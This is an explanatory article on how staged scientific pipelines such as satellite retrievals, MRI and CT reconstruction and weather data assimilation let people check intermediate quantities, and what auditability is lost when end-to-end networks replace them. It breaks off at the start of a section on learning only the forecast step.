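# What auditability is lost when end-to-end learning replaces staged scientific pipelines

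## What is a staged scientific pipeline, and what can be checked inside it?

A staged scientific pipeline is a computation that runs in steps, each of which passes a quantity with a defined meaning to the next. Most measuring instruments send their data through one. For example, an Earth-observing satellite sends down raw detector readings, and software converts them into calibrated units, then into a property of the air or the ground, and then into a map of that property. NASA's *Data Processing Levels* numbers these steps, from Level 0 (raw data) through Level 1B (instrument units) and Level 2 (geophysical variables) to Level 4 (model output, or results that combine several measurements). The intermediate quantity passed between steps may be an image, a temperature, an energy or a list of detected objects, and anyone who knows its definition can examine it without first understanding the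 rest of the computation.

In many fields, researchers now replace some or all of the steps with an end-to-end model, a neural network that goes from raw input to final output without requiring anything in between to have a defined meaning. The numbers passed between the network's layers form a latent representation, and nobody has assigned them a physical meaning. Medical imaging, weather forecasting, chemistry and the control of cars and fusion experiments have all moved partly in this direction, often getting better results or using fewer resources. The change affects auditability, the extent to which someone other than the builder can check that a result has a sound basis and find where an error entered. People who supervise AI systems face a similar problem when they choose between judging a system's steps and judging only its results.

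A supermarket checkout is a familiar staged pipeline. The scanner reads barcodes to identify the items, looks up their prices, and adds them to get a total. A customer who doubts the total can read the receipt and find that the melon was charged twice. If a camera above the trolley instead fed a network that output only the total, the result might be right more often than the scanner's, but a customer with a wrong total would have no list of items and prices to check.

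Many self-service tills also weigh the shopping. The till adds up the known weights of the scanned items and compares the sum with the reading on the scale. That sum is a forward model, an equation that predicts what an instrument would record if the world were in a given state. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is the residual. A residual of 400 grams means something in the bag is missing from the list or the scale is faulty.

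### Five checks

Suppose a pipeline estimates the reaction rate in a chemical plant's tank from a sensor's voltage. The first stage converts voltage to temperature at 20 °C per volt. The second converts temperature to reaction rate, using the rule that the rate is 1.00 at 60 °C and doubles with every further 10 °C. The tank is at 60 °C, so the sensor should put out 3.0 V, but it has drifted and puts out 3.3 V. The pipeline therefore reports 66 °C and a rate of 2^0.6, or about 1.52, which is about 50% above the true rate.

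The simplest check is to compare an intermediate quantity with an independent measurement. A reference thermometer in the tank reads 60 °C and reveals the 6 °C gap. Climate scientists do the same with NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2 (OCO-2), a satellite that records reflected sunlight. Its software estimates XCO2, the average share of carbon dioxide in a column of air, and a network of ground stations called TCCON estimates the same quantity from below. Das, Kiel and colleagues (2025) report in *Comparisons of the v11.1 Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2 (OCO-2) XCO2 Measurements* that the average gap between the two was 0.20 parts per million (ppm) or less in every observing mode, after quality filtering and bias correction.

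Conservation of energy can reveal the drift without any thermometer. Suppose the tank holds one kilogram of water that started at 20 °C, and the heater has delivered 168 kilojoules. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes 4.19 kilojoules, so the temperature can rise by only 40 degrees, to 60 °C, unless the reaction gives off heat. Reaching 66 °C would have taken 193 kilojoules. OCO-2's software applies a similar consistency test before attempting a full estimate. Carbon dioxide absorbs sunlight in two separate infrared bands, and both sample the same air, so the amounts of gas derived from them should agree. The software discards scenes where the ratio of the two amounts is too far from one, because cloud or haze has probably disturbed the light (O'Dell, Eldering and colleagues, 2018, *Improved retrievals of carbon dioxide from Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2*).

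People can also use the intermediate quantity to predict the raw data, then look at the residual, which is the measured value minus the predicted one. For the tank, the forward model is V = T/20. The pipeline's 66 °C gives a prediction of 3.3 V, which matches the sensor reading. The residual is zero and the check misses the drift, because a single unknown temperature can always be chosen to fit a single reading. With a second, healthy sensor, the readings are 3.3 V and 3.0 V. The temperature that fits both best is 63 °C, which predicts 3.15 V for each, leaving residuals of +0.15 V and −0.15 V. These show that something is wrong, but they are not enough to identify the bad sensor.

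Gravitational-wave astronomers have far more readings than unknowns, and one of their standard tests is to examine the residual. General relativity predicts a waveform h(t) for a pair of merging black holes with given masses and spins. The astronomers find the waveform that best fits the detector record d(t), subtract it, and check whether the residual r(t) = d(t) − h(t) looks like noise. For *GWTC-5.0* (2026), a set of tests of general relativity, the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations compared the power left over after each event with the power in 200 nearby stretches of signal-free data. Among 72 events from the newest data, the two least noise-like residuals had p-values of 0.03, meaning that noise alone would leave at least that much power 3% of the time. Chance should produce about two such values in 72 events, so these two residuals are consistent with noise.

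Even if there had been leftover structure, its cause would still have been uncertain. *A Catalog-Wide Study of Gravitational-Wave Residuals in GWTC-4 and GWTC-5* (2026) lists inaccurate waveforms, poorly modelled instrument noise and other data-quality faults as possible sources. The detectors have also had the same problem as the tank. The original calibration for an event called GW240925 was wrong, and the collaborations revised it. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2026), in *GW240925 and GW250207*, used the astrophysical signals as a further check on calibration.

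Finding the stage where an error entered takes more than one comparison. Suppose a laboratory measures the tank's true rate as 1.00 while the computer gives 1.52. At least three faults would produce that number:

| Fault | Voltage | Pipeline temperature | Thermometer | Computed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor has drifted | 3.3 V | 66 °C | 60 °C | 1.52 |
| Conversion set to 22 °C per volt | 3.0 V | 66 °C | 60 °C | 1.52 |
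| Rate formula too high by half | 3.0 V | 60 °C | 60 °C | 1.52 |

Comparing the two temperature columns shows whether the rate formula is at fault. If it isn't, applying a known test voltage to the converter's input shows whether the sensor has drifted or the conversion is wrong. With a model that maps voltage directly to rate, an engineer can see only the voltage and the wrong rate. The engineer could still rebuild the missing stage by hand, using the sensor's data sheet to work out that 60 °C should give 3.0 V, but nobody can do that for a camera image or a satellite spectrum.

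Physicists went through such a search in 2011 and 2012, after the OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos from CERN and found them apparently faster than light. The result depended on a chain of timing links, each with its own delay. OPERA's repeat measurement, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), lists these delays separately, for example 7,046 ± 1 nanoseconds for the transmission of the clock signal. Because each link had a recorded delay, the team could measure it again. The corrected text of the original paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), identifies two faults, a badly connected 8.3-kilometre optical fibre and a clock that ran 0.124 parts per million fast. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) describes supporting evidence from muon timings, which showed OPERA's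 clock out of step with a neighbouring detector's by about 73 nanoseconds from mid-2008 until the team repaired the fibre.

Several of these checks were used together on OCO-2. Comparison with TCCON ground stations showed that an earlier version of its software gave XCO2 values 1–3 ppm too high over the far southern oceans in winter. O'Dell and colleagues reran one bad sounding hundreds of times from different starting guesses. Some runs settled on a thick ice cloud and fitted one carbon dioxide band poorly. Others put a thin layer of sulphate particles high in the atmosphere, fitted that band better, and gave XCO2 values 3–4 ppm lower, close to those from the ground stations. Other satellites had detected such a layer after volcanic eruptions in 2015, and the next version of the software included it. The poor fit could also have come from a film of ice on the satellite's detector, which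 leaves nearly the same mark on the spectrum.

The fifth check replaces one stage's output and reruns the rest. An engineer changes 66 °C to 60 °C, and if the computed rate falls to 1.00, the rate formula is sound. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) did this to a system that captioned photographs in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*. Paid online workers corrected one component's output, the researchers fed the correction back in, and other workers scored the new captions. Correcting the object detector improved the results by 18%, correcting the language model by 3%, and correcting the final ranking step by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranking.

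Replacing a stage's output with a corrected one can make the final result worse, because stages adapt to each other's faults. In one of Nushi and colleagues' examples, workers deleted a computer that the detector had wrongly listed in a picture of a teddy bear with glasses. The language model rated a teddy bear with glasses improbable, and the new caption described a person. Replacement can also show how much of a failure came from earlier stages. In *PCFBench* (2026), a benchmark for photonic device design, giving every stage correct inputs raised the overall score of a pipeline built on the small model GPT-4o-mini from 0.215 to 0.380, so most of the shortfall came from the stages themselves.

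### When an intermediate quantity is worth checking

These checks are useful when the quantity being checked has a fixed meaning, the final output depends on it, and there is something independent to compare it with.

A temperature in degrees Celsius means the same thing next year and in another plant, but the 417th number in a network's third layer may have a different role after the network is retrained. Labeling the modules in a diagram does not fix their roles either. A designer may intend one module for vision and another for planning, but nothing in end-to-end training holds them to those roles, as Glasmachers (2017) pointed out in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*.

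Dependence is easier to overlook. The plant's network could, for example, compute the rate directly from the voltage and have a second output that displays a temperature for the operators. The display can then show a correct 60 °C beside a wrong rate, because the network didn't use that temperature to compute the rate. One way to check for dependence is to overwrite the temperature. If the rate doesn't change, it doesn't depend on the displayed value.

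A reference can be only partly independent of the estimate it is used to check. OCO-2's software estimates surface pressure using a weather model's value as its starting point, and its developers then compare the estimate with that same model. Agreement with the model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a ground station. Even an independent reference may fail to test the right thing, as happened in *On the potential of a neural-network-based approach for estimating XCO2* (Bréon, David and colleagues, 2022).

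The team had trained a network to estimate XCO2 directly from OCO-2's spectra, using values from an atmospheric model called CAMS as the targets. The network matched TCCON about as well as NASA's physics-based software did. But downwind of large coal power stations in South Africa, NASA's product showed several peaks of about 5 ppm and the network showed none. The team then trained a similar network to estimate the date and latitude of each measurement from the same inputs, and its typical errors were only 61 days and 7 degrees. Their best explanation is that the original network had relied on proxies for time and place and returned roughly the CAMS value for them. CAMS was accurate enough for a copy of it to pass the TCCON comparison. The plumes were absent from CAMS, so a network could reproduce them only by measuring CO2 from the spectra. A second XCO2 network, which was not given the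 band that carried most of the information about the date, did reproduce them.

### How much the learned model replaces

In the mildest form of replacement, a learned model takes over one stage and the others stay the same. Bréon and colleagues' network does this within the chain that leads from satellite readings to emissions estimates. Its output is still XCO2, with the same definition and references as before, which is how the team caught the fault. But they lost everything inside the stage, such as the surface pressure and haze layers that O'Dell and colleagues could inspect.

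A more thorough replacement learns every stage but keeps the quantities passed between them. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) studies Aardvark Weather, which has a learned encoder, processor and decoder. The encoder still outputs a gridded analysis, the estimated state of the atmosphere from which a forecast starts. *MIND-Stack* (2025) takes a related approach to vehicle navigation, in which the modules can be trained jointly for the driving task while position and heading error remain physical variables.

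Joint training can change what those variables mean. Suppose two networks replace the tank's two stages and are trained together on measured rates alone. The first could learn a conversion of 22 °C per volt and the second a formula that gives 1.00 at 66 °C. The predicted rates would then all be right even though every "temperature" was wrong. To prevent this, the builders have to score the temperature during training as well, or hold one of the stages to a known equation.

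In the most complete form of end-to-end learning, nothing between input and output has a defined meaning. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 vehicle whose network turned a camera image and laser ranges into a steering direction through 29 hidden units. Many designs fall between this form and a staged pipeline. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes driving systems that train end to end but add intermediate objectives or representations to make the network easier to interpret. An intermediate output, such as a list of detected objects, is of little use to an auditor if the steering doesn't depend on it.

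### Why researchers train end to end

There is a strong case for giving up intermediate quantities, starting with the information each one discards. An object detector in a car typically passes on a box and a label, as Kapse notes, and the planner never receives the rest of the scene. The tank's single temperature leaves out any rapid flicker in the voltage, which might have been the first sign of boiling. A network that works from the raw signal can use any information the signal contains.

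Engineers also tune each stage of a pipeline for its own target. Tuning the tank's first stage for the smallest average temperature error treats a one-degree error at 20 °C and at 80 °C as equally bad, but the error at 80 °C affects the rate 64 times as much. End-to-end training directs every learning step at the final goal, which Glasmachers counts among its main advantages. It also doesn't require people to label the intermediate outputs, so it can use much more data. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) stresses this advantage for driving.

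Staged pipelines can also require a lot of computing. OCO-2's software adjusts about 55 parameters, step by step, for each measurement over land, and it has roughly 100,000 cloud-free measurements to process a day. Bréon and colleagues tried a network partly because of that computing load and partly because the physics-based estimates needed empirical corrections anyway. Almeida and colleagues say end-to-end weather systems need a fraction of the computing that the conventional pipeline does, although their own ensemble remains considerably behind the leading operational one.

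Glasmachers doubted that end-to-end training would scale. When he chained small modules that were each easy to train alone, each added module made training them together take about ten times as much effort, and a digit classifier with four such modules on top learned nothing. These were toy networks built to stress the method, and engineers have since trained far larger systems end to end, so his warning about unenforced roles has held up better than his doubts about scaling.

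The strongest argument for end-to-end learning is its accuracy. In *Differentiable modeling to unify machine learning and physical models and advance Geosciences*, Shen, Appling and colleagues (2023) cite many studies in which networks clearly beat conventional models of rivers, soils and crops. They conclude that the older models had left information in the data unused. A pipeline can therefore have a meaningful number at every stage and still predict less accurately than a network. But Shen and colleagues also note that a network outputs only the quantities it was trained to output. So a hydrologist whose network correctly predicts a flood from rainfall cannot use it to show that the river rose because the soil was already saturated.

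## What can no longer be checked when a network makes or skips the medical image?

An MRI scan leads to a diagnosis in three steps. The scanner records radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in the body, a computer turns the signals into images, and a radiologist reads the images. CT follows the same order with X-rays. Scanner makers already sell neural networks that help make the image, and researchers are testing networks that go from the signal to an answer without making an image.

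### The conventional chain

During an MRI scan, magnetic field gradients make nuclei in different places give off slightly different signals. Each reading measures how strongly one pattern of light and dark stripes is present in the slice. Coarse stripes carry the overall shapes and fine stripes carry the edges. The full grid of readings is called k-space, and the inverse Fourier transform adds the stripes together to make the image. A CT scanner measures how much the body weakens X-ray beams sent through it from many angles. Those readings form a sinogram, which the classic formula, filtered backprojection, turns into an image of a slice.

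Because these formulas are fixed, anyone with the raw data can rerun them. They can also run the image through the forward model to predict the readings, then examine the residual, the difference between the predicted and actual readings. Once there is an image, a second radiologist can look at the same spot and compare it with last year's scan or with another sequence, a different scanner setting that brings out other properties of the tissue. A surgeon can take a sample from the place the radiologist points to.

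Faults in the early steps also tend to leave recognisable marks. One corrupted k-space reading adds faint stripes across the whole image, and too little signal makes it grainy. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note that medical professionals can often recognise such artefacts as imaging errors.

Aliasing is a good example because it comes from the most obvious way to speed up a scan, taking fewer readings. Suppose a row of four pixels has the brightnesses 0, 0, 8, 0. Four readings are enough to recover it exactly. If the scanner skips every second reading and the computer puts zeros in the gaps, the inverse Fourier transform gives 4, 0, 4, 0. The bright spot is now half as bright, and a ghost has appeared half an image away. In a head scan, the same fault puts a faint copy of the skull across the brain, which a radiologist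 would be unlikely to mistake for anatomy.

Engineers could reduce aliasing before they used neural networks. Parallel imaging uses several receiver coils, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it, to separate the overlapping copies. Compressed sensing uses an explicit optimisation to search for a simple image that fits the readings. Both methods let scanners skip readings. With parallel imaging, the images get visibly noisier as the scan gets faster.

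### Images made by a network

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, write the forward model of an accelerated scan as y = M ⊙ F(x), where y is the measured data, x is the image, F is the Fourier transform, and M is a mask that keeps only the readings the scanner took. A reconstruction network learns to recover x from y, typically by training on pairs of incomplete and complete scans.

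In the four-pixel example, the rows 0, 0, 8, 0 and 8, 0, 0, 0 produce the same two readings when the scanner skips the other two. A network trained on people whose bright spot is in the third position will return 0, 0, 8, 0 for everyone. For a patient whose spot is in the first position, that result is wrong, but it has no ghost and looks as clean as a correct one. Real scanners collect far more information, but several different images can still fit the readings, and training biases the network towards those that resemble its training images.

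This is why errors from a network can look like anatomy. People in the field call these errors hallucinations, whether the network has invented a structure or removed a real one. Kc and colleagues show a CT slice that a network had sharpened by a factor of four. It contained two loops of bowel where the patient had one continuous loop, along with a plaque-like structure that didn't exist. Neither error was apparent until the researchers compared the slice with the normal-resolution original.

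A network can also remove the grain that would have warned a radiologist about a weak signal. The signal-to-noise ratio rises with the square root of the number of readings, so a scan with a quarter of the readings has half the ratio. In parallel imaging, the added noise is concentrated where the coils are worst at separating the overlapping copies of the image. Siemens Healthineers' Deep Resolve Boost smooths those regions, and fine detail there may blur. Zeller warns in *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, a guide for Siemens customers, that the smooth appearance "can be misleading" to people trained on conventional images.

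Siemens's remedy is a preview that shows a conventional reconstruction of the same fast scan. Zeller suggests choosing less ambitious settings if one wouldn't feel confident making a clinical decision from the preview. This restores the warning for whoever sets up the protocol, but not for a radiologist who later receives only the smooth version.

What a radiologist can compare depends on the product. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, explain that tools built into the scanner often give users no access to the data that went into the network. Other tools work on finished images, so the radiologist can compare the input with the output. Neither kind leaves the radiologist a slower conventional scan for comparison, because the fast one has replaced it. Haller et al. point out that radiologists may still be held responsible for evaluating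 the tool, and that nobody has made clear how they should do so.

In one case reported by Haller et al., an accelerated scan of a patient's lower spine showed an uneven patch that could have passed for a tumour, but a conventional scan several days later was normal. They suggest that the shorter scan may have changed how the moving spinal fluid appeared, or left the fluid less time to recover its signal between pulses. Either would be a fault in the acquisition, not the network. Someone could look for the patch in the network's input image, but with only the final image they would have to guess which stage to fix.

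### What the clinical studies show

Early warnings came from research systems. In 2020, Antun and colleagues showed that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the raw measurements could cause large artefacts in a network's images. Haller et al. reply that a real scanner is extremely unlikely to produce noise in exactly the wrong pattern, and that other studies found learned reconstruction fairly robust to such manipulation. But in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, where teams reconstructed images from incomplete scans, some entries contained false brain structures without any deliberate interference. Iagaru and colleagues note that even top-ranked entries had hallucinations.

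Hospitals now use commercial products, usually to make scans two to four times faster. Haller et al. asked vendors for published studies of their tools and collected 82 on tools supplied by scanner makers. Researchers judged image quality by eye in 94% of these studies and measured noise or contrast over a large region, also in 94%. Only 22% clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions. Most tested diagnostic performance in some form, but a tool can do well on large, obvious lesions and still lose small ones.

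Measurements over large regions can improve while the image gets worse. Haller et al. show an example in which an experimental network for sharpening brain scans added a small false lesion, enlarged one fluid-filled space and erased another, yet the usual signal-to-noise measurement might have gone up. This was a research tool under extreme conditions, but they also show a case from a commercial product. A patient's conventional scan showed several probable tiny metastases, which seemed to have disappeared on an accelerated follow-up scan. The next conventional scan showed them again. A doctor with only the first two scans could have concluded that the lesions were gone.

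*Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for neuroradiology* (Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, 2026) compared accelerated scans made with Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product, with standard scans. In the results that Iagaru and colleagues quote, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and 95.7% of the accelerated sequences were as good as the standard ones or better. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artefacts, and in 27.3% artefacts were more pronounced. Some important regions, including the hippocampus and brainstem, were less clearly outlined.

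These results are compatible because a quality score describes how an image looks as a whole. The 84.8% figure counts scans with artefacts of any kind, not just false lesions, and it is Iagaru and colleagues who present these artefacts as hallucinations. In two patients, though, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there, so anyone who compared the images could see the mistake.

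Several studies are more favourable:

| Study | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected stroke, prospective | 211, of whom 79 had a stroke | Interchangeable with conventional MRI on most quality measures, in under a quarter of the time |
| Routine brain, neck and spine scans, retrospective | 26, with 113 pairs of sequences | Image quality preserved in half the time |
| Suspected inflammation of the optic nerve, prospective | 59 | Faster scans and more conspicuous lesions |
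| Shoulder scans | 121 | Good image quality in seven minutes |

The stroke result, which AuntMinnie and Diagnostic Imaging's *Can Deep Learning MRI Have an Impact in Suspected Stroke Cases?* report, is strong evidence for a common and urgent use. The routine-scan study, *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, used four neuroradiologists who didn't know which method had made each image. But all the scans came from one machine at one centre over three weeks, so the result may not hold for other scanners and hospitals. The optic nerve study, *Deep learning–accelerated contrast-enhanced 3D MRI for acute optic neuritis* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), had two blinded readers, and one of its authors works for the scanner maker GE Healthcare. The shoulder team itself called for rigorous testing against external reference standards, according to Morton in *7-minute shoulder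 MRI scans are feasible*.

*Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* addresses a question closer to treatment. It covers 33 brain tumour patients scanned within 48 hours of surgery, when doctors need to know whether any tumour is left. The results favour the learned images, and the study also examines how these images affect the amount of remaining tumour that readers perceive. But a study of 33 patients could easily miss an uncommon error. If a fault affected one patient in 50, there would be about an even chance that it affected none of the 33.

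Other results are mixed. *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* found that learned reconstruction gave sharper edges in eye-socket scans of 25 patients. But the more experienced of its two readers preferred conventional images for the inside of tissues, and confidence in detecting lesions did not differ significantly between the two methods. *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans* reports a benefit for the hippocampus from the same Siemens product that Hakim and colleagues found inadequate there. Its team had tuned the scan settings for the hippocampus, which may explain the difference.

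Haller et al. think hallucinations are probably rare at the speeds hospitals use. They say radiologists can look for shapes that don't fit the anatomy, or for a structure that appears in only one slice or sequence. Both checks are sensible, and comparing sequences worked in Hakim and colleagues' temporal-lobe cases. That comparison works less well if the same network has processed every sequence, and a missing lesion gives the radiologist nothing odd to notice. Haller et al. also say that nobody has reported hallucinations from commercial tools used with recommended protocols. But their own case of vanishing metastases came from a commercial tool, so this claim depends heavily on what counts as a recommended protocol.

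The conventional scan isn't a perfect reference either. Haller et al. show a pair of brain scans in which the conventional version took 3 minutes 38 seconds and the accelerated one 45 seconds. A restless patient could easily spoil the longer scan by moving, so when two versions disagree, the accelerated one may be right.

Errors too small to see can still affect later measurements. In one study of people with multiple sclerosis, whole-brain volume was 0.9% lower on average in accelerated scans than in standard ones, while the volume of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, was 4% higher. Haller et al. compare this with the brain's normal shrinkage of about 1% a year and the 3% a year seen in Alzheimer's disease. A hospital that switched from standard to accelerated scans between a patient's two visits could therefore record about a year's normal shrinkage in a brain that hadn't changed.

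### Comparing images patch by patch

Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration developed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC) to find hallucinations automatically. Common quality scores average over a whole image, so one false loop of bowel barely changes them. sFRC instead moves a small window across the network's image and a reference image and compares the two patches at each position.

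It splits each patch into stripe patterns, as in k-space, and groups them into rings from coarse to fine. For each ring it calculates

FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

where F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier values of the two patches, the asterisk marks a complex conjugate, and the sums run over the ring. The result is 1 if the patches match perfectly at that level of detail and near 0 if they are unrelated. Coarse patterns nearly always match. The finest ones rarely do, because they are mostly noise even in two good scans of the same person. The useful information lies in between, so sFRC finds the level of detail at which agreement drops below a set value. If this happens too early, it flags the patch as a possible hallucination.

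People have to decide what counts as "too early", and they can set the threshold using patches that experts have marked as hallucinated or a theoretical calculation of what the scan could have recovered. A strict threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more patches that are fine. Kc and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of CT restoration and on accelerated MRI. The method also detected hallucinations in images produced by conventional explicit optimisation, so networks are not the only source.

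The main limitation of sFRC is that it needs a reference image from a fully sampled scan of the same patient, reconstructed with a standard formula such as filtered backprojection or the inverse Fourier transform. A manufacturer or regulator can collect such scans before hospitals use a product and estimate how often it adds structures that aren't there. In routine use, the hospital no longer takes the full scan, so a radiologist can't use sFRC to check whether a spot on a particular patient's image is real.

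In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025), three readers compared two learned reconstructions in 47 patients. Such a comparison is a reasonable way to choose between products, but a lesion missing from both reconstructions would not show up as a difference.

### Diagnosis without an image

A network can also work directly on the readings. In 2018, Lee and colleagues introduced SinoNet, which used CT sinograms to identify the body part or detect bleeding inside the skull. It did about as well as networks that used ordinary CT images, and better when there were few X-ray angles. The team had computed the sinograms from existing CT images, so a radiologist could still look at the corresponding slice for any answer. Later researchers used selected parts of k-space to calculate a risk score for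 prostate cancer.

If a hospital keeps a complete set of k-space readings, it can skip the image and still make it later if someone questions the network's answer. This works because the Fourier transform loses no information. If the scanner never collected enough readings, no one can make the image later.

*An imageless magnetic resonance framework for fast and cost-effective decision-making* (González-Cebrián, García-Cristóbal and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting lesions without making an image. The method, Imageless Magnetic Resonance Diagnosis, sends 30 radio pulses and records how the signal fades after each one. The signal fades at different rates in different tissues. T2, one measure of this fading, is about 67 milliseconds in healthy white matter and 174 in multiple sclerosis lesions. The signals from a whole slice of the brain add together, and a network estimates from the total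 how many millilitres of lesion the slice contains. If the estimate is above a threshold, the method reports a lesion.

The team tested this entirely in simulation. They added artificial lesions to 17 digital models of brains, known as phantoms, which gave 935 slices. They used 15 phantoms to train the network and two to test it. Each simulated scan took about three seconds. One version used a single magnetic gradient, which gives a little information about position, and the other used none:

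| | One gradient | No gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting lesions (AUC) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Estimating volume (R²) | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Lesion slices detected | 92% | 83% |
| Healthy slices flagged | 1.4% | 16% |
| Largest lesion missed | 0.06 mL | 0.26 mL |

AUC is the chance that a random slice with a lesion gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. R² is the share of the variation in lesion volume that the estimates explain. The paper's abstract gives an AUC close to 0.95 and an R² close to 0.99, but no single version achieved both.

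The test was also small. The rates for the single-gradient version correspond to 35 of 38 lesion slices detected and one false alarm in 72 healthy slices. At 55 slices per phantom, that would average about 0.8 false alarms per healthy brain. A screening test would need a rule for combining results across slices, and the team lists whole-brain models as future work.

González-Cebrián and colleagues found that false alarms in the version with no gradient tended to come from slices with more tissue overall. A large healthy slice can produce a signal similar to that of a smaller slice with a small lesion. The team could discover this because they had built the slices and knew what was in them. With only the three-second signal from a real patient, no auditor could tell which kind of slice had produced it.

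A second reader could still use the fading curves to check whether the scanner was working and how noisy the signal was, and the estimated volume to check whether a positive answer was a close call. Repeating the scan would take only three seconds and would expose an error caused by random noise, but a large healthy slice would probably set off the same false alarm every time. The reader could not see where a lesion was, whether it was the same one as last year, or whether the patient had another disease that the network was never trained to find.

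A physics-based method can provide other intermediate quantities to check in place of the image. The team also tried one that searches for the tissue amounts and fading rates that best reproduce the measured signal. An auditor could compare those fading rates with published values and examine the residual. When the simulated tissues varied as they do between people, this method estimated volume better than the network (R² of 0.87 against 0.71). But it wrongly flagged 45% of healthy slices, about twice the network's rate, so having quantities to check did not make its yes-or-no answers reliable.

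The argument for giving up the image is mainly about cost and access. González-Cebrián and colleagues say that MRI is scarce largely because scanners have to make pictures for people to look at. Making pictures requires strong, extremely uniform magnets and precise gradients, and most of the scanning time is spent recording position. A device used to answer only one question could be much simpler. For hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, they suggest a handheld scanner with parts costing less than €3,000. They describe the work as an early demonstration, far from ready for use, and real patients will be harder than phantoms.

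People who would otherwise get no scan do not lose an image when a network skips it. A cheap test could help them by sending those with positive results for a conventional MRI, which would also identify the false positives. Those with negative results would not normally get an MRI, so a clinic would also have to scan some of them to estimate how many lesions the test was missing.

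## What do weather centres lose when forecasts come straight from observations?

Forecasters can soon check a forecast against the actual weather. But a poor forecast does not show whether a satellite instrument had drifted, the estimate of the current atmosphere was wrong, or the forecast model moved a storm too slowly. The conventional pipeline helps forecasters separate these causes because it produces that estimate as a map before it predicts anything. Some newer systems skip this step and go straight from instrument readings to a forecast.

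### The conventional chain

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which national weather services across Europe rely on, receives about 800 million observations a day. After quality control, about 60 million are available to its forecasting system, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues (2026) in *From space to forecast*. Most come from satellites, and the rest from weather stations, aircraft, ships, buoys and radiosondes (instrument packages carried up by balloons).

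A satellite measures radiation, not air temperature, in a set of wavelength bands, or channels. Many channels respond mainly to one layer of the atmosphere. To compare the satellite's readings with a weather model, ECMWF needs a forward model, which weather scientists call an observation operator. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation CY50R1* writes it as H(x), where x is the state of the atmosphere.

The next step, data assimilation, combines the observations with a short forecast from the previous cycle, called the background. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, searches for the state x that minimises

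J(x) = ½(x − x_b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − x_b) + ½ Σᵢ(yᵢ − Hᵢ(Mᵢ(x)))ᵀRᵢ⁻¹(yᵢ − Hᵢ(Mᵢ(x)))

Here x_b is the background, yᵢ are the observations at time i, and Mᵢ is the forecast model run from the start of the time window to time i. B and R describe the typical size of errors in the background and the observations. The first term penalises states that are far from the background, and the second penalises states that don't fit the observations.

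Suppose there is only one temperature to estimate. The background is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees. Minimising (x − 10)² + (12 − x)²/4 gives 10.4 °C. The result stays close to the background because the thermometer is less reliable.

The analysis is the state that minimises J. A forecast model steps it forward in time, and post-processing then corrects known local errors or estimates details too small for the model's grid.

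### How departures expose a failing instrument

Before assimilating an observation, ECMWF calculates its background departure:

d = y − H(x_b)

In the thermometer example, d is +2 °C. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes these departures as the core of ECMWF's monitoring. The background includes information from earlier observations but not from the one under test, so the comparison is reasonably independent.

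A single departure could come from an error in the thermometer or in the forecast. ECMWF's *Interpretation of data selection information* makes the same point about weather stations, which ECMWF sometimes excludes while staff investigate. Thousands of departures are more informative. If one satellite's channel reads 0.5 degrees too warm around the world and the same channel on other satellites doesn't, the forecast is probably not the cause. Other weather centres use many of the same instruments, so ECMWF can also compare its statistics with theirs. An anomaly that appears at only one centre probably comes from that centre's processing.

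Nobody can inspect millions of readings by hand, so ECMWF uses automatic alarms. Dahoui describes two kinds of limit. Soft limits lie five standard deviations from recent statistics and catch sudden changes. A slow drift can shift the recent statistics too, so staff also set hard limits by hand from long records. According to ECMWF's newsletter, a newer version of the alarm system uses a neural network to find abnormal statistics and a second learned model to classify them. Machine learning can therefore help with this check without changing how the departures are defined.

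On 19 April 2013, the alarms went off for several channels of ATMS, a microwave instrument on the NPP satellite, because its departures had suddenly become more scattered. Dahoui's *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF* reports that the moon had drifted into the view that the instrument used for calibration. ECMWF had been relying on flags supplied with the data to remove such readings, but the method for setting those flags was still being developed.

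Faults like this are routine. In January 2026, ECMWF excluded one channel of the AMSU-A microwave instrument on the Metop-C satellite because its noise was increasing. In March it excluded a different channel of the AMSU-A on Metop-B because its quality had degraded, according to ECMWF's log of data events. A fault in one channel can also affect the others through the software. In June 2025, ECMWF blocked the whole AIRS infrared instrument for over two weeks because of noise in a single channel, which the system used to detect clouds in the other channels' readings.

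### Learning only the forecast step

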